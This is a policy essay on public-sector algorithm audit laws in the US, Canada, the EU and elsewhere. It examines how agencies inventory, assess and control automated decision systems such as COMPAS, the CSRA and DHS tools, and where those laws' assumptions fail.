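# Public-sector algorithm audits: what the laws assume about government AI systems, and whether the assumptions hold

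## What do algorithm audit laws ask of government agencies, and what do they take for granted?

Public agencies in many countries use software to score, rank or sort people, including benefit claimants, travelers and prisoners. Lawmakers usually call such software an automated decision system. The term covers anything from a simple scoring formula to machine learning, as long as the output makes or assists a decision about a person. Over the past decade, governments have begun to regulate these systems. Most of the rules require an agency to list the systems it uses or to write down their risks in advance. Far fewer provide for an algorithm audit, which is an independent check of a system against a stated standard, intended to hold someone accountable for the result.

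In 2021, Washington State's Department of Corrections used the Washington Offender Needs Evaluation, or WA ONE, to predict how likely each of about 27,000 adults in its charge was to reoffend and to assign each a risk tier. For people under supervision in the community, the tier was the main factor in how often and in what way an officer checked on them. A companion needs assessment influenced which programs a prisoner joined and, because prisons offer different programs, could affect where that prisoner served time. These details come from the Office of the Chief Information Officer's *Automated Decision-Making Systems Workgroup Report* (2021), which the state legislature ordered to get advice on how to review and audit such tools.

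An auditor examining WA ONE would need a standard, perhaps the state's anti-discrimination law, and the department's scores together with records of what people later did. The auditor could then check whether people in the same tier reoffended at similar rates whatever their race or sex. The auditor would also have to check whether officers followed the tier or overrode it, and whether anyone had updated the tool after the state supreme court threw out Washington's drug possession law in early 2021. The findings would then have to reach someone with the power to change the tool, and it isn't obvious who that is. The legislature had told the department to adopt a risk assessment recommended by the Washington State Institute for Public Policy, a research body, but the department was responsible for the tool's content, testing and monitoring.

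The work done in 2021 was more modest. A workgroup of agency staff, researchers and advocates held ten two-hour meetings on a budget of $12,000. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, drafted questions about WA ONE, and the department answered them. Members then sent follow-up questions and spent one meeting on the replies. They wanted to know how large a role the department had played in designing the system, and whether the public, auditors or even the system's owners could see how the algorithm worked. This kind of questioning shows what an agency knows about its tool but does not test whether the tool does what the agency believes.

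### Audits, inventories and assessments

Laws use the word "audit" loosely. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, the word may refer to anything from a self-assessment to a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, found that recent technology legislation often treats risk assessment, conformity assessment, compliance and auditing as interchangeable. They studied online platforms, but public-sector rules use these terms no more consistently.

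An inventory is an official list of the systems that agencies use. Some governments, including those of Amsterdam and Helsinki, publish theirs as registers. A good inventory tells outsiders that a system exists and what it is for, which is necessary for auditing the system but not sufficient.

An impact assessment is an agency's own written forecast of a system's risks, usually made before the system goes live. The original idea was to let affected people help decide whether a system was suitable at all. But *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, found that most assessments at the time were used for internal self-assessment, often stayed unpublished, and had not substantively involved affected communities.

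Conformity assessment comes from European product-safety law. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market or into service. For some applications, an outside organization called a notified body audits the provider's documentation. The assessment covers the product as the provider supplies it, not how well a particular welfare office then uses it.

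Unlike all of these, an audit measures the system against a standard that the audited organization did not set for itself. The German Marshall Fund illustrates the difference with US privacy settlements, under which the Federal Trade Commission requires companies to obtain an outside assessment of their privacy programs. These assessments check whether a program conforms to the company's own goals. Google once submitted one that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which courts ruled against it several times over its services. The Fund calls it audit-washing when a weak check makes a system or a company look more trustworthy than anyone has shown it to be.

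Audits vary in scope. A technical audit examines inputs and outputs to test a narrow hypothesis, such as whether a risk score errs more often for one racial group. A regulatory audit is more like a financial audit. It checks for compliance and may also examine the wider effects of the system's use. A technical audit of WA ONE could examine only the scores, while a regulatory audit would also examine the officers, the paperwork and the appeals process.

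Audits also vary by who does them, and auditors with more access tend to have less independence. Staff who audit their own agency's system can usually get access to the code and the people involved, but they report to the managers whose project they are judging. In a commissioned audit, the agency or its vendor (the company that supplies or runs the system) chooses and pays the auditor. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the auditors delivered a scathing 89-page report in 2020. The company was not obliged to follow the recommendations, and its chief operating officer said it would not make "every change they call for". Outside auditors are independent of the agency, but journalists and academics often have only black-box access, which means they can see a system's inputs and outputs but not its code, weights or training data. A supreme audit institution, a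 country's official auditor of public spending, can in principle have both independence and a legal right to the files. So can an inspector general, a watchdog office inside a US agency with legal powers to investigate that agency.

### What the rules require in December 2026

The study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership was the first to compare how such policies worked in different countries. The researchers built a database of more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments, nearly all in Europe and North America, and interviewed officials and campaigners close to their implementation. They found principles, bans, registers, impact assessments and audits, but audits were not a standard tool for government systems anywhere. National auditors in Sweden, the Netherlands and France had examined algorithms case by case as part of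 their general remit.

Governments have passed many new laws in the five years since, but none of the rules in the table below requires an agency to submit its systems to regular outside audits.

| Rule | What it requires | Who checks | What follows a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, AB 302 | The state technology department lists agencies' high-risk systems and reports yearly | Two legislative committees receive the report | The act names no penalty |
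| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Agencies list AI uses yearly; they test, assess and monitor high-impact ones | A reviewer inside the agency; the White House budget office can ask for proof | The agency must stop the use, unless it has a waiver |
| New York State, LOADinG Act as amended | Agencies report AI systems to a state inventory and publish a list of employment tools | The state technology office compiles the inventory | The inventory and disclosure sections name no penalty |
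| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Departments complete and publish an impact assessment before a system goes live | Peer reviewers, from impact level 2 upward | Measures at the Treasury Board's discretion |
| EU AI Act | Public bodies assess effects on fundamental rights before using most stand-alone high-risk systems, from December 2027 | The provider, plus a notified body for some systems; national authorities | Fines, if the member state applies them to public bodies |

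The United Kingdom also uses a register. In 2024 its government made the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for publishing information about algorithmic tools, mandatory for central departments by policy rather than statute. The standard requires disclosure but not an audit.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023) defines a high-risk system as one that assists or replaces human discretion in decisions with "a legal or similarly significant effect", such as decisions about housing, jobs, credit, health care or criminal justice. A tool like WA ONE would very probably count. The act excludes the University of California, the courts, the legislature and most appointed boards. For each listed system, the department must describe the decisions the system supports, the alternatives, the data it uses and the measures, "if any", against error or bias. The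 act mentions audits only as one example of such a measure.

The federal definition leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, and New York's inventory leaves out "basic automation" and similar rule-based programs. But a hand-written points formula can deny someone a benefit just as a neural network can. Washington's workgroup warned in 2021 that simple rule-based systems pose significant risks if they affect many people or high-stakes decisions.

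Even when software is clearly AI, an agency's own judgment can determine whether the stricter duties apply. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum (M-25-21) from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, reserves most of its safeguards for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum lists purposes for which AI is presumed to be high-impact, including pre-employment screening and hiring. In August 2026, however, the government's personnel agency advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). The two positions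 are compatible only if such tools inform a hiring decision without being a principal basis for it, and it is hard to tell from the text how to make that distinction in practice. An agency that decides a listed use is not high-impact must document the decision and publish a summary of it.

Once a use does qualify, the federal duties are the most detailed of those compared here. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) calls this memorandum and the Biden-era one it replaced "intermediate instruments", tools that turn broad principles into structures and procedures. Before deployment, the agency must test the system and write an impact assessment. The assessment compares the expected benefit with the existing process, summarizes the data and its fitness for the purpose, and describes possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop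 the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, give the people affected access to human review and appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document all this. The memorandum exempts the intelligence agencies from these practices and does not apply to AI inside national security systems.

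Canada gets a similar result with a scored questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is mandatory and has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The score sets the system's impact level, which determines the safeguards that apply. Under the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the senior official in charge of the program must release the results before the system goes into production and update them when its function or scope changes. From level 2 upward, the project also needs peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Peer review is the closest thing in the table to a routine second opinion, although the department still answers the questionnaire itself.

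New York's law has had the least settled history. The LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government) became law in December 2024 with two strong provisions. It required agencies to make impact assessments, and it barred them from using an automated system to deliver public benefits, or where rights were at stake, without continued review by trained people who had the authority to change the outcome. An amending bill in the New York State Senate (2025) replaced both provisions with an inventory of AI systems and a yearly list of automated tools for employment decisions. The amendment became law in February 2025, ten months before the original provisions would have taken effect.

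In December 2025 another act restored the assessments and extended them to every state and local government agency. Two months later a further amendment, which began as a bill in the New York State Senate (2026), repealed them again. Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act* traces the sequence and notes that neither round of assessments ever bound an agency. The institute is a think tank that wants to loosen the law's other half, a set of protections against replacing public employees with AI, but its chronology matches the bills. The remaining accountability measures are the inventory and the employment list, which local governments need to publish only "to the extent feasible".

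In Europe, the main duties on public bodies have not yet taken effect. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported. It delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as education, migration and access to essential services, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 of the AI Act requires of public bodies also applies from 2 December 2027. Authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring high-risk systems already in service into compliance, according to a SAIG timeline drawn up before the amendment was published.

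### Seven assumptions

All of these rules depend on conditions within agencies that a statute can require but cannot create. Earlier writers have identified several of these conditions. The German Marshall Fund argues that any audit regime must settle who audits, what they audit, why and how. The 2021 study of first-wave policies observed that audits assume inspection helps produce an independent account of how a system works. Audits of government systems depend on seven such conditions.

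1. *The agency knows its systems.* Inventories presuppose it, since a central office can only compile what agencies report. In April 2025 New York's state comptroller found that the state had no functioning inventory of its AI, more than a year after a statewide policy on acceptable use took effect.

2. *One body controls each system.* The federal memorandum has a single official sign for the risk. But Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, noted that an organization adopting AI rarely makes all the relevant choices about it. Many come with the product, and their effects may show only once the system is in use. WA ONE had a legislature, a research institute and a department behind it.

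3. *Records exist, and auditors get them.* OMB evidently foresaw trouble here. Where an agency has no access to the code, model or data, the memorandum tells it to query the service and observe the outputs, or to hand test data to the vendor and obtain the results. In that last arrangement the vendor runs the test of its own product.

4. *The model is the thing to test.* The federal requirements attach to the AI functionality rather than to the whole information system around it. Harm can arise in the surroundings, for example when a caseworker with no time to think approves whatever the screen recommends. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes this tendency, known as automation bias, and concludes that many discrimination risks are similar whether a decision is fully or only partly automated.

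5. *There is a standard to test against.* Accuracy looks like an obvious one until someone asks what the system should be accurate about. In the 1980s a British medical school wrote a program to sort applications and based it on past admissions decisions. The program discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds, because the staff had. An audit that compared its choices with the staff's would have passed it. Some laws do name a measure, among them New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software, but most of the rules above leave the choice to the agency.

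6. *The auditor is independent and able.* The federal reviewer must have stayed out of the system's development, yet still works for the agency that wants to deploy it. Hiring outsiders brings other problems. Terzis and colleagues warn that large audit firms may reduce algorithm auditing to standardized routines and spread the work across subcontractors on tight timelines. They were writing about platforms, where the firms' clients are companies, so the warning carries over to government only as far as agencies buy from the same firms.

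7. *A finding leads to correction.* Of the two US state laws and the federal memorandum, only the memorandum tells agencies to stop using a non-compliant system. It leaves the agency to apply that rule to itself, and it creates no rights for the public. A person whom a faulty system has harmed would need some other law to go to court.

### Why government systems may be easier to audit

There are good reasons to think these worries apply more to companies than to governments. A company can usually keep its software secret and choose who may examine it. Public bodies must disclose some information, and people have used public records requests to uncover parts of government systems. Central offices can also have powers over agencies that few outsiders have over a company. Under *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 103-E*, the state technology office "may ask and shall receive" from any agency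 the information it needs for the inventory. Federal agencies must share custom-built AI code with one another and, where practicable, publish it.

Even before they used algorithms, public bodies also needed legal authority for what they did and had to follow a fair procedure. Canada's guide to peer review describes the whole directive as a way to keep automation compatible with administrative law. An auditor of a benefits system can therefore start from the statute that defines who is entitled to the benefit, whereas an auditor of a social media feed must first ask what the feed should do. Governments also already have permanent auditors with staff and budgets. The Swedish, Dutch and French national auditors were examining algorithms before any of the rules in the table except Canada's existed.

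This case is strongest on records, standards and independence. It is weaker on the first two assumptions, because an agency cannot disclose a system that nobody there has recognized as one, and a legal standard does not settle which of several bodies must meet it. The federal duty to publish code also does not apply where a contract forbids publication, so agencies that buy systems on vendors' terms may be able to disclose little more than a private customer could.

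## Do agencies know which systems they use?

An audit duty reaches only the systems that someone has listed. A system may be missing from a list because nobody in the agency recognized it as an automated decision system, because the agency decided that the legal definition did not cover it, or because the agency knew about it and left it out of the public version. An outsider usually can't tell which reason applies, yet they call for different responses. A thorough search will find a system that nobody recognized, but it won't settle a disagreement over whether the legal definition covers a system the agency already knows about.

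### California's count of zero

AB 302 required the California Department of Technology to complete its first inventory of high-risk systems by September 2024. The department emailed the information officers of 204 state agencies, sent weekly reminders and received 198 responses. No agency reported a high-risk system, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

At the time, the state's corrections department was using COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool that scores prisoners' needs and helps decide which programs they enter. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* notes that the department has used COMPAS for at least a decade. The Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, also reported nothing. Around Christmas 2020, it had paused benefits for 1.1 million people after Thomson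 Reuters tools gave claimants fraud scores. The news organization CalMatters reported that about 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. When CalMatters asked whether the algorithm was still running, the department refused to answer, saying its fraud detection was confidential.

Jonathan Porat, the technology department's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that interpreting the law was up to the agencies. "I only know what they report back up to us," he said. Even when the department could see that an agency had a contract for a system, it did not know whether or how the agency was using it.

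The California Department of Technology's second *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, published in June 2026, surveyed 182 agencies. That was fewer than the first time, largely because the first survey had counted each California State University campus separately. All but seven agencies responded, and the department excused those seven, mostly because another agency had answered for them. This time four agencies reported eight systems.

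| System | Agency | What it does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Scores prisoners' needs and recommends rehabilitation programs | In use |
| California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Predicts felony arrest within three years of release on parole | In use |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Recommends sanctions for parole violations, and whether to end parole | In use |
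| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in remote exams | In use |
| Turnitin AI writing detection | California State University | Estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a student's text | In use |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment Development | Sorts unemployment claims by fraud risk | In use |
| Cannabis Product Image Analyzer | Cannabis Control | Checks whether packaging might appeal to children | In development |
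| Customized GPT for job applications | California State University | Identified applicants who met minimum qualifications | Trial, ended October 2025 |

The prison tools have serious consequences. The CSRA uses a person's age, gender and criminal record to produce a score from 1 to 5. The corrections department bars anyone with a 5 from its community reentry programs, and parole officers supervise that person as "High Control".

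State regulations require the corrections department to use both COMPAS and the CSRA, so the department as an institution must have known about them. Its first answer must have depended on how it read the definition or who filled in the form. The survey went to information officers, and someone who manages networks may not know how parole agents use the scores.

KPBS reported that the technology department attributed the higher count to examining responses more thoroughly and meeting with agencies to question them. This explains less than it seems to, because the department says its staff interviewed the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Those interviews could confirm an entry or lead an agency to withdraw it, but they could not uncover a system at an agency that had answered "none". All agencies could, however, file a late supplement. Press coverage of the first report may also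 have made agencies more careful, though nobody has shown this.

### How a system drops out of the count

AB 302 applies two tests to software. The first is whether it is an automated decision system, which the act defines as a process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". The process must issue a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, that assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. The act excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, identity tools, calculators, databases and datasets.

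A system that passes the first test must also qualify as high-risk. The act names six high-risk areas: housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

The phrase "assist or replace" is broad enough to cover a system even when a person makes the final decision. The Employment Development Department reports that a human reviews all output from its fraud detection system, and the system is still on the list. But the technology department's checklist also includes a question about whether staff used the output for an immediate decision or as part of "a more comprehensive review process". The statute makes no such distinction, and an agency could take the question to imply that extensive human review lowers the risk.

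The act also leaves unclear whether it covers systems outside its six areas. It introduces them with the word "including", which would normally make them examples. The technology department's checklist treats them that way too, and the inventory contains two systems from other areas, unemployment insurance and cannabis regulation. Yet the department also observes that the six areas do not cover tax systems. Both of California's main tax agencies were surveyed, and neither reported a high-risk system. They may have none, but an outsider cannot tell from the inventory whether they use software that selects people for tax audits or flags returns as fraudulent. Such software could affect someone as seriously as an unemployment fraud score does.

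Each agency decides how these tests apply. The technology department says the state has a "federated governance model", in which agencies are responsible for their own submissions and any amendments. The department can advise, ask questions, and excuse an agency from the survey. Its account of the process does not suggest that it can add a system over an agency's objection.

Six agencies reported a total of seven systems as high-risk and later withdrew those reports. The technology department agreed with every withdrawal, and most look reasonable. The state's stem cell institute had listed a cybersecurity product. The transportation department had listed two traffic research tools that make no decisions about individuals. The California Science Center had listed a system whose automated decision features were switched off. These agencies seem to have reported more than they needed to.

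The Department of Health Care Access and Information's withdrawal of a funding portal is harder to assess. The department withdrew it partly because the portal uses no machine learning, statistical modeling, AI or data analytics "in determining eligibility". It also stated that the portal does not materially affect any natural person, which would justify the withdrawal if the applicants are organizations. If individuals also apply, the software may be using fixed rules to decide who is eligible for public money, and the act does not cover that.

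Some systems fall outside the law whatever an agency decides. CalMatters pointed out that it does not apply to local governments, which often use AI in policing, or to school districts. In late 2023 the governor ordered a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI in executive agencies, but the technology department refused to give CalMatters a copy because it considered disclosure an unnecessary security risk.

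### Canada's register of 409 systems

Canada's federal government published a register in November 2025 that covers AI systems at any level of risk. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analyzed all 409 entries, which came from 42 federal organizations. They counted the answers in the register's standard fields, such as who uses each system, who built it and whether it draws on personal information. They then coded the written descriptions using a framework for public-sector algorithms. The framework covers the data and uncertainty in a system, the laws, resources and training around it, and the discretion staff exercise.

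One researcher did the initial coding and refined it in discussion with the other three. The team did not calculate how often independent coders would have agreed, so its counts are more reliable than its judgments about what the descriptions leave out. The study covers only what departments wrote in the register, not how well the systems work.

About 86% of the systems are for government employees rather than the public. Many summarize documents, translate, search or answer staff questions. About 44% were still in development and 39% were in production. Nearly a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses.

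A tool used only by staff can still affect the public. The Canada Border Services Agency's Fuzzy Search flags high-risk travelers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review the flags, so a reader can't tell whether a flag triggers a mandatory check or is one of many factors officers consider. An auditor would at least know that the system exists and which agency to ask, which is more than they could learn from California's first inventory.

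The government has more than 200 departments and agencies, but only 42 appear in the register. Some of the others may use no AI. Das and colleagues note that Chinook is also missing, which is more telling because the immigration department uses it to process applications for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. They say the department may have left it out deliberately or listed it under another name. The department has described Chinook as a tool built on Microsoft Excel that contains no AI. If that is right, the rules of an AI register allow its omission, but the register is then of little use to an applicant who wants to know how an officer handled the file.

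Few of the register's entries have a completed impact assessment. Das and colleagues cite an earlier count by a tracking project at Western University, in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools had a published official assessment. Canada's directive doesn't require an assessment for every tool, so the share that complies could be higher.

### Homeland Security: complete entries, disputed labels

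US federal agencies have been compiling AI inventories for several years, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has checked them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that 15 of the 20 agencies that reported AI uses had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Some left out basic facts, such as whether a system was in use yet. The Department of Homeland Security, which polices the country's borders and immigration, was among the 15, and GAO still found gaps in the newer inventory the department submitted in March 2024.

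In February 2026, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security's January inventory of AI systems contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The improvement took more than two years, during which GAO, an outside auditor, kept checking the inventory.

GAO's finding concerned the contents of the filing, not the accuracy or effects of the systems. The entry for Mobile Fortify, for example, gives little information about either. Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use this app to identify people from face images, fingerprints and photographs of identity documents, and DHS classifies it as high-impact. On whether the agency monitors the tool for harm to privacy and civil rights, the entry reads "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established," but it includes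 no monitoring results or error rate. According to the entry, ICE does not test or evaluate the matching models, which another agency operates.

*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that such entries don't let the public assess the risks of particular systems. This is compatible with GAO's finding, because an agency can fill in every field and reveal very little. But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford also make the stronger charge that DHS and ICE fall short of even the minimal standards that the Trump administration set.

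The best support for that charge comes from how DHS exempts uses presumed to be high-impact, a step that agencies must document. FedScoop reported that DHS appeared to use this exemption heavily in the January inventory. After DHS updated the inventory in June 2026, a critic told FedScoop that a written justification was "the minimum standard every downgrade should meet" and that DHS had applied it inconsistently. DHS also raised a Transportation Security Administration screening tool to high-impact and described the safeguards, which the same critic took as proof that reclassification can work.

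DHS does classify many systems as high-impact. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 35 high-impact law enforcement uses in the 2025 inventory. The dispute is over tools such as ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting), which extracts people's addresses from records such as warrants and rap sheets. DHS presumed ELITE to be high-impact but then decided it was not, reasoning that officers review and validate the leads before deciding what to do.

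ELITE would probably count under California's test, because it assists a decision with legal effects. The federal test asks whether the output is "a principal basis" for the decision, so agencies can cite human review as a reason to leave a tool out. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defense a fallacy. Froude works for Democracy Forward, an advocacy group that often opposes the administration, but the objection has merit. A careful officer can reject a bad address but can't consider one that the tool never extracted, so the tool still shapes the decision.

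The department's position has some merit, though. If any influence on an officer made software high-impact, an ordinary search of a warrant database would need an impact assessment. Evidence of how often officers reject ELITE's leads, and how they find people without it, would help decide the case. EconoTimes' account of the entry includes no such figures.

Some federal agencies leave AI systems out of their public inventories even though they have counted them internally. The DHS inspector general found 66 AI uses that the department had listed internally but excluded from public reporting without a formal justification, EconoTimes reported. Records that advocacy groups obtained through a lawsuit show that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23, according to Lawfare. The FBI's top AI official disclosed in 2026 that the bureau had 139 approved uses,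 more than double its public entries, FedScoop reported. An auditor with access to the internal lists would have found these systems easily. Federal law requires publication only where practicable, so some of the omissions may be lawful.

### The Small Business Administration's missing inventories

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, is a closer example of an agency that did not know which AI systems it used. Federal reporting requirements date from 2020, but the SBA published its first AI inventory in March 2026. Its officials told GAO that they could not determine why earlier inventories had not appeared, citing missing documentation and turnover among the staff responsible. By then, the agency had paused its use of AI while it revised its policies, except for seven pilot or pre-pilot projects.

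In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general reported that the agency still had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) describes the inspector general's main example, a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans that was not in the inventory. In January the SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir, a data analysis company, for fraud prevention work, which it expanded in July.

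The inspector general believed that the pilot met the federal definition of high-impact AI. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag a loan as fraudulent. They may have reasoned that investigators would decide whether a flagged loan was actually fraudulent. But the federal safeguards are meant to be in place before deployment, and a pilot that nobody lists or classifies can become a working system before anyone tests it.

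The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a process for collecting every AI use and another for identifying high-impact ones. The inspector general found an unlisted system because it could question managers and did not depend on the agency's own form. California's technology department had no comparable way to check an answer of "none".

### Counts in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

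For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organizations and found 433 AI systems in use or on trial. The organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems. Only 5% appeared in the public algorithm register, though registration was not legally required at the time. When an auditor with legal powers asked, agencies could name far more systems than they had published.

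The Court still relied on what the organizations told it, so its count of 433 is a minimum. No organization could report a system that it had failed to recognize. The Court had looked inside nine algorithms in an earlier audit, but that takes much longer than a survey.

The United Kingdom's experience suggests that a mandate alone does little at first. In January 2025, there were only 33 records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which had become mandatory the year before, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). In a 2023 National Audit Office survey of 87 government bodies, 37% were already using AI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one organization may run several tools and some tools fall outside the standard, but 33 records is still few for the whole of government given how many bodies were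 using AI.

### Systems that turn out not to be AI

Agencies also list systems that are not AI. Two of the inventories that GAO checked in 2023 included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. In a separate review of cybersecurity at DHS, GAO found that one of the two AI uses the department had listed was not AI. DHS had not been checking whether its entries were described correctly.

Utah made the same kind of mistake when its attorney general's office signed a contract worth about $20 million with Banjo, a company that promised to use AI to detect emergencies and crimes as they happened, from sources such as traffic cameras and social media. The state suspended the contract in 2020 after reporters revealed the founder's past involvement with a white supremacist group. The state auditor then set out to examine the system for privacy risks and algorithmic bias, and reported in 2021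 that it did not use techniques that the industry would recognize as AI. The attorney general's office had accepted Banjo's account of a successful demonstration, a simulated child abduction, without verifying it.

A false entry like this wastes an auditor's time, but it can also reveal that officials bought a capability they had not checked, as happened in Utah. An inventory based only on the vendor's description would have repeated the vendor's claim. A product that turns out to contain no AI can still be harmful, since a surveillance tool can invade people's privacy with ordinary software.

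### How much should a list cover?

A broad definition covers simple tools that affect people. Suppose a housing office ranks applicants with a spreadsheet that adds up points for income, family size and time on the waiting list. If an official chose the points by hand, the spreadsheet probably falls outside California's definition, because nobody derived it from statistical modeling or data analytics. The definition would probably cover a spreadsheet with the same points, and so the same ranking, if a consultant had chosen them by fitting a model to past cases.

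The objection to listing spreadsheets is that government offices use so many, and most have nothing to do with decisions about individuals. If agencies had to list them all, staff would spend their time on forms and readers would struggle to find the few entries that matter. Canada's register already has a mild version of this problem, because its hundreds of entries include translation and coding assistants alongside border screening tools.

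California legislative staff analyzed a bill that would have required state agencies to assess the risks of algorithms behind "consequential decisions". They estimated that it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, rising to billions, CalMatters reported. A source familiar with the analyses pointed out that these figures are hard to reconcile with an inventory that found no high-risk systems. Porat could not fully explain the difference, but suggested that agencies might be considering future systems.

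The estimates are for assessing systems, however, and listing one costs far less. An entry needs little more than the system's name, the decision it affects and the person responsible. A government could require an entry for any tool, including a spreadsheet, that scores, ranks or flags people in decisions about benefits, liberty, work or similar matters, and require a full assessment only for the systems with the most serious effects. Spreadsheets that track office supplies would stay off the list because they play no part in such decisions. The rule would still miss tools that affect people indirectly, such as software that selects neighborhoods for inspection, unless it mentioned them.

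California also provides some evidence that the wording of the definition is not the main problem. The corrections department reported no high-risk systems in 2024 and three in the next survey, although both surveys used the same statutory definition, which was already broad enough to cover COMPAS. A broader definition would not have corrected the first answer, because no one outside the department had both the information to challenge it and the authority to change it.

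## Who owns and controls a government AI system?

Once a system is listed, most rules assign the next duties to the agency that uses it. Under the federal memorandum, for example, the agency must test a high-impact system, monitor it and stop using it if it does not comply. An agency can meet all these duties only if it can see how the system works and change it. Many agencies can meet only some of them, because they share control of the software with other organizations.

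"Ownership" of a system can refer to at least five separate things. The first is legal title to the code, which is the right to inspect, copy and modify the software. The second is control of the data, which is the ability to correct the records the system uses. The third is the power to set thresholds, such as how high a score must be before a benefit claim counts as suspicious. The fourth is the power to switch the system off, which can exist without the first three, since a customer with no rights in the code can usually stop using the product. The fifth is legal responsibility for the decision about the person. An agency that ranks applicants with its own spreadsheet has all five, but an agency that buys software rarely does.

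California's fraud detection tool for unemployment insurance shows how the powers over an AI system can be divided. According to the California Department of Technology, the tool compares claims with data from outside sources and sorts them into high, medium and low risk. The Employment Development Department then decides whether to ask a claimant for more information.

| Power | Who has it | Limits |
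| --- | --- | --- |
| Title to the code | Presumably Thomson Reuters, which supplies the product | The department can use the software but probably can't rewrite it |
| Control of the data | The department for its own claim files, outside suppliers for the rest | The department can't correct a supplier's records |
| Setting thresholds | The department and the vendor, which "fine-tune models and logic" together | The inventory does not specify who has the final word |
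| Switching it off | The department | Staff would have to return to slower manual checks |
| Legal responsibility | The department | An administrative law judge can overturn a finding that someone is ineligible |

Front-line staff review all of the tool's output, so they influence individual cases but not the scoring. The state's central technology office lists the tool but does not run it. Suppose an audit found that the tool wrongly flagged people who had recently moved. The department could tell its staff that same day to ignore those flags. Thomson Reuters would have to change the score, and if the cause was an outdated address file, the company that maintains the file would have to correct it.

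### A score the corrections department cannot change

Control can be just as divided when no company is involved. The CSRA, the corrections department's score for predicting felony arrests, is free and non-proprietary, according to *California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA)*, a profile by the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance. An auditor would therefore face no trade secret in learning how the score works. Three researchers developed it in 2009, and it has 22 items covering criminal history and demographics. The University of California, Irvine, has revalidated the automated scoring program. Before any update, the university and the department run the algorithm separately to check the output's accuracy.

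Yet the department reports that it "cannot change automated CSRA scores". Anyone who wants to appeal a score must write to the county that reported the criminal history behind it, because the program calculates the score from a rap sheet, the state's record of a person's arrests and prosecutions. The state Department of Justice keeps these records, but most of the information in them comes from sheriffs, police, probation departments, district attorneys and courts, according to San Diego County's *Correcting Errors in California Department of Justice Criminal History Records*. If a rap sheet includes someone else's conviction, the county must correct its report and the Department of Justice must update the sheet before the program can produce a different score.

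A good argument for this arrangement is that the county, not the corrections department, has the case file. If prison staff overwrote a score but the rap sheet stayed wrong, the error might return the next time the program ran, and employers and licensing boards would still see the false conviction.

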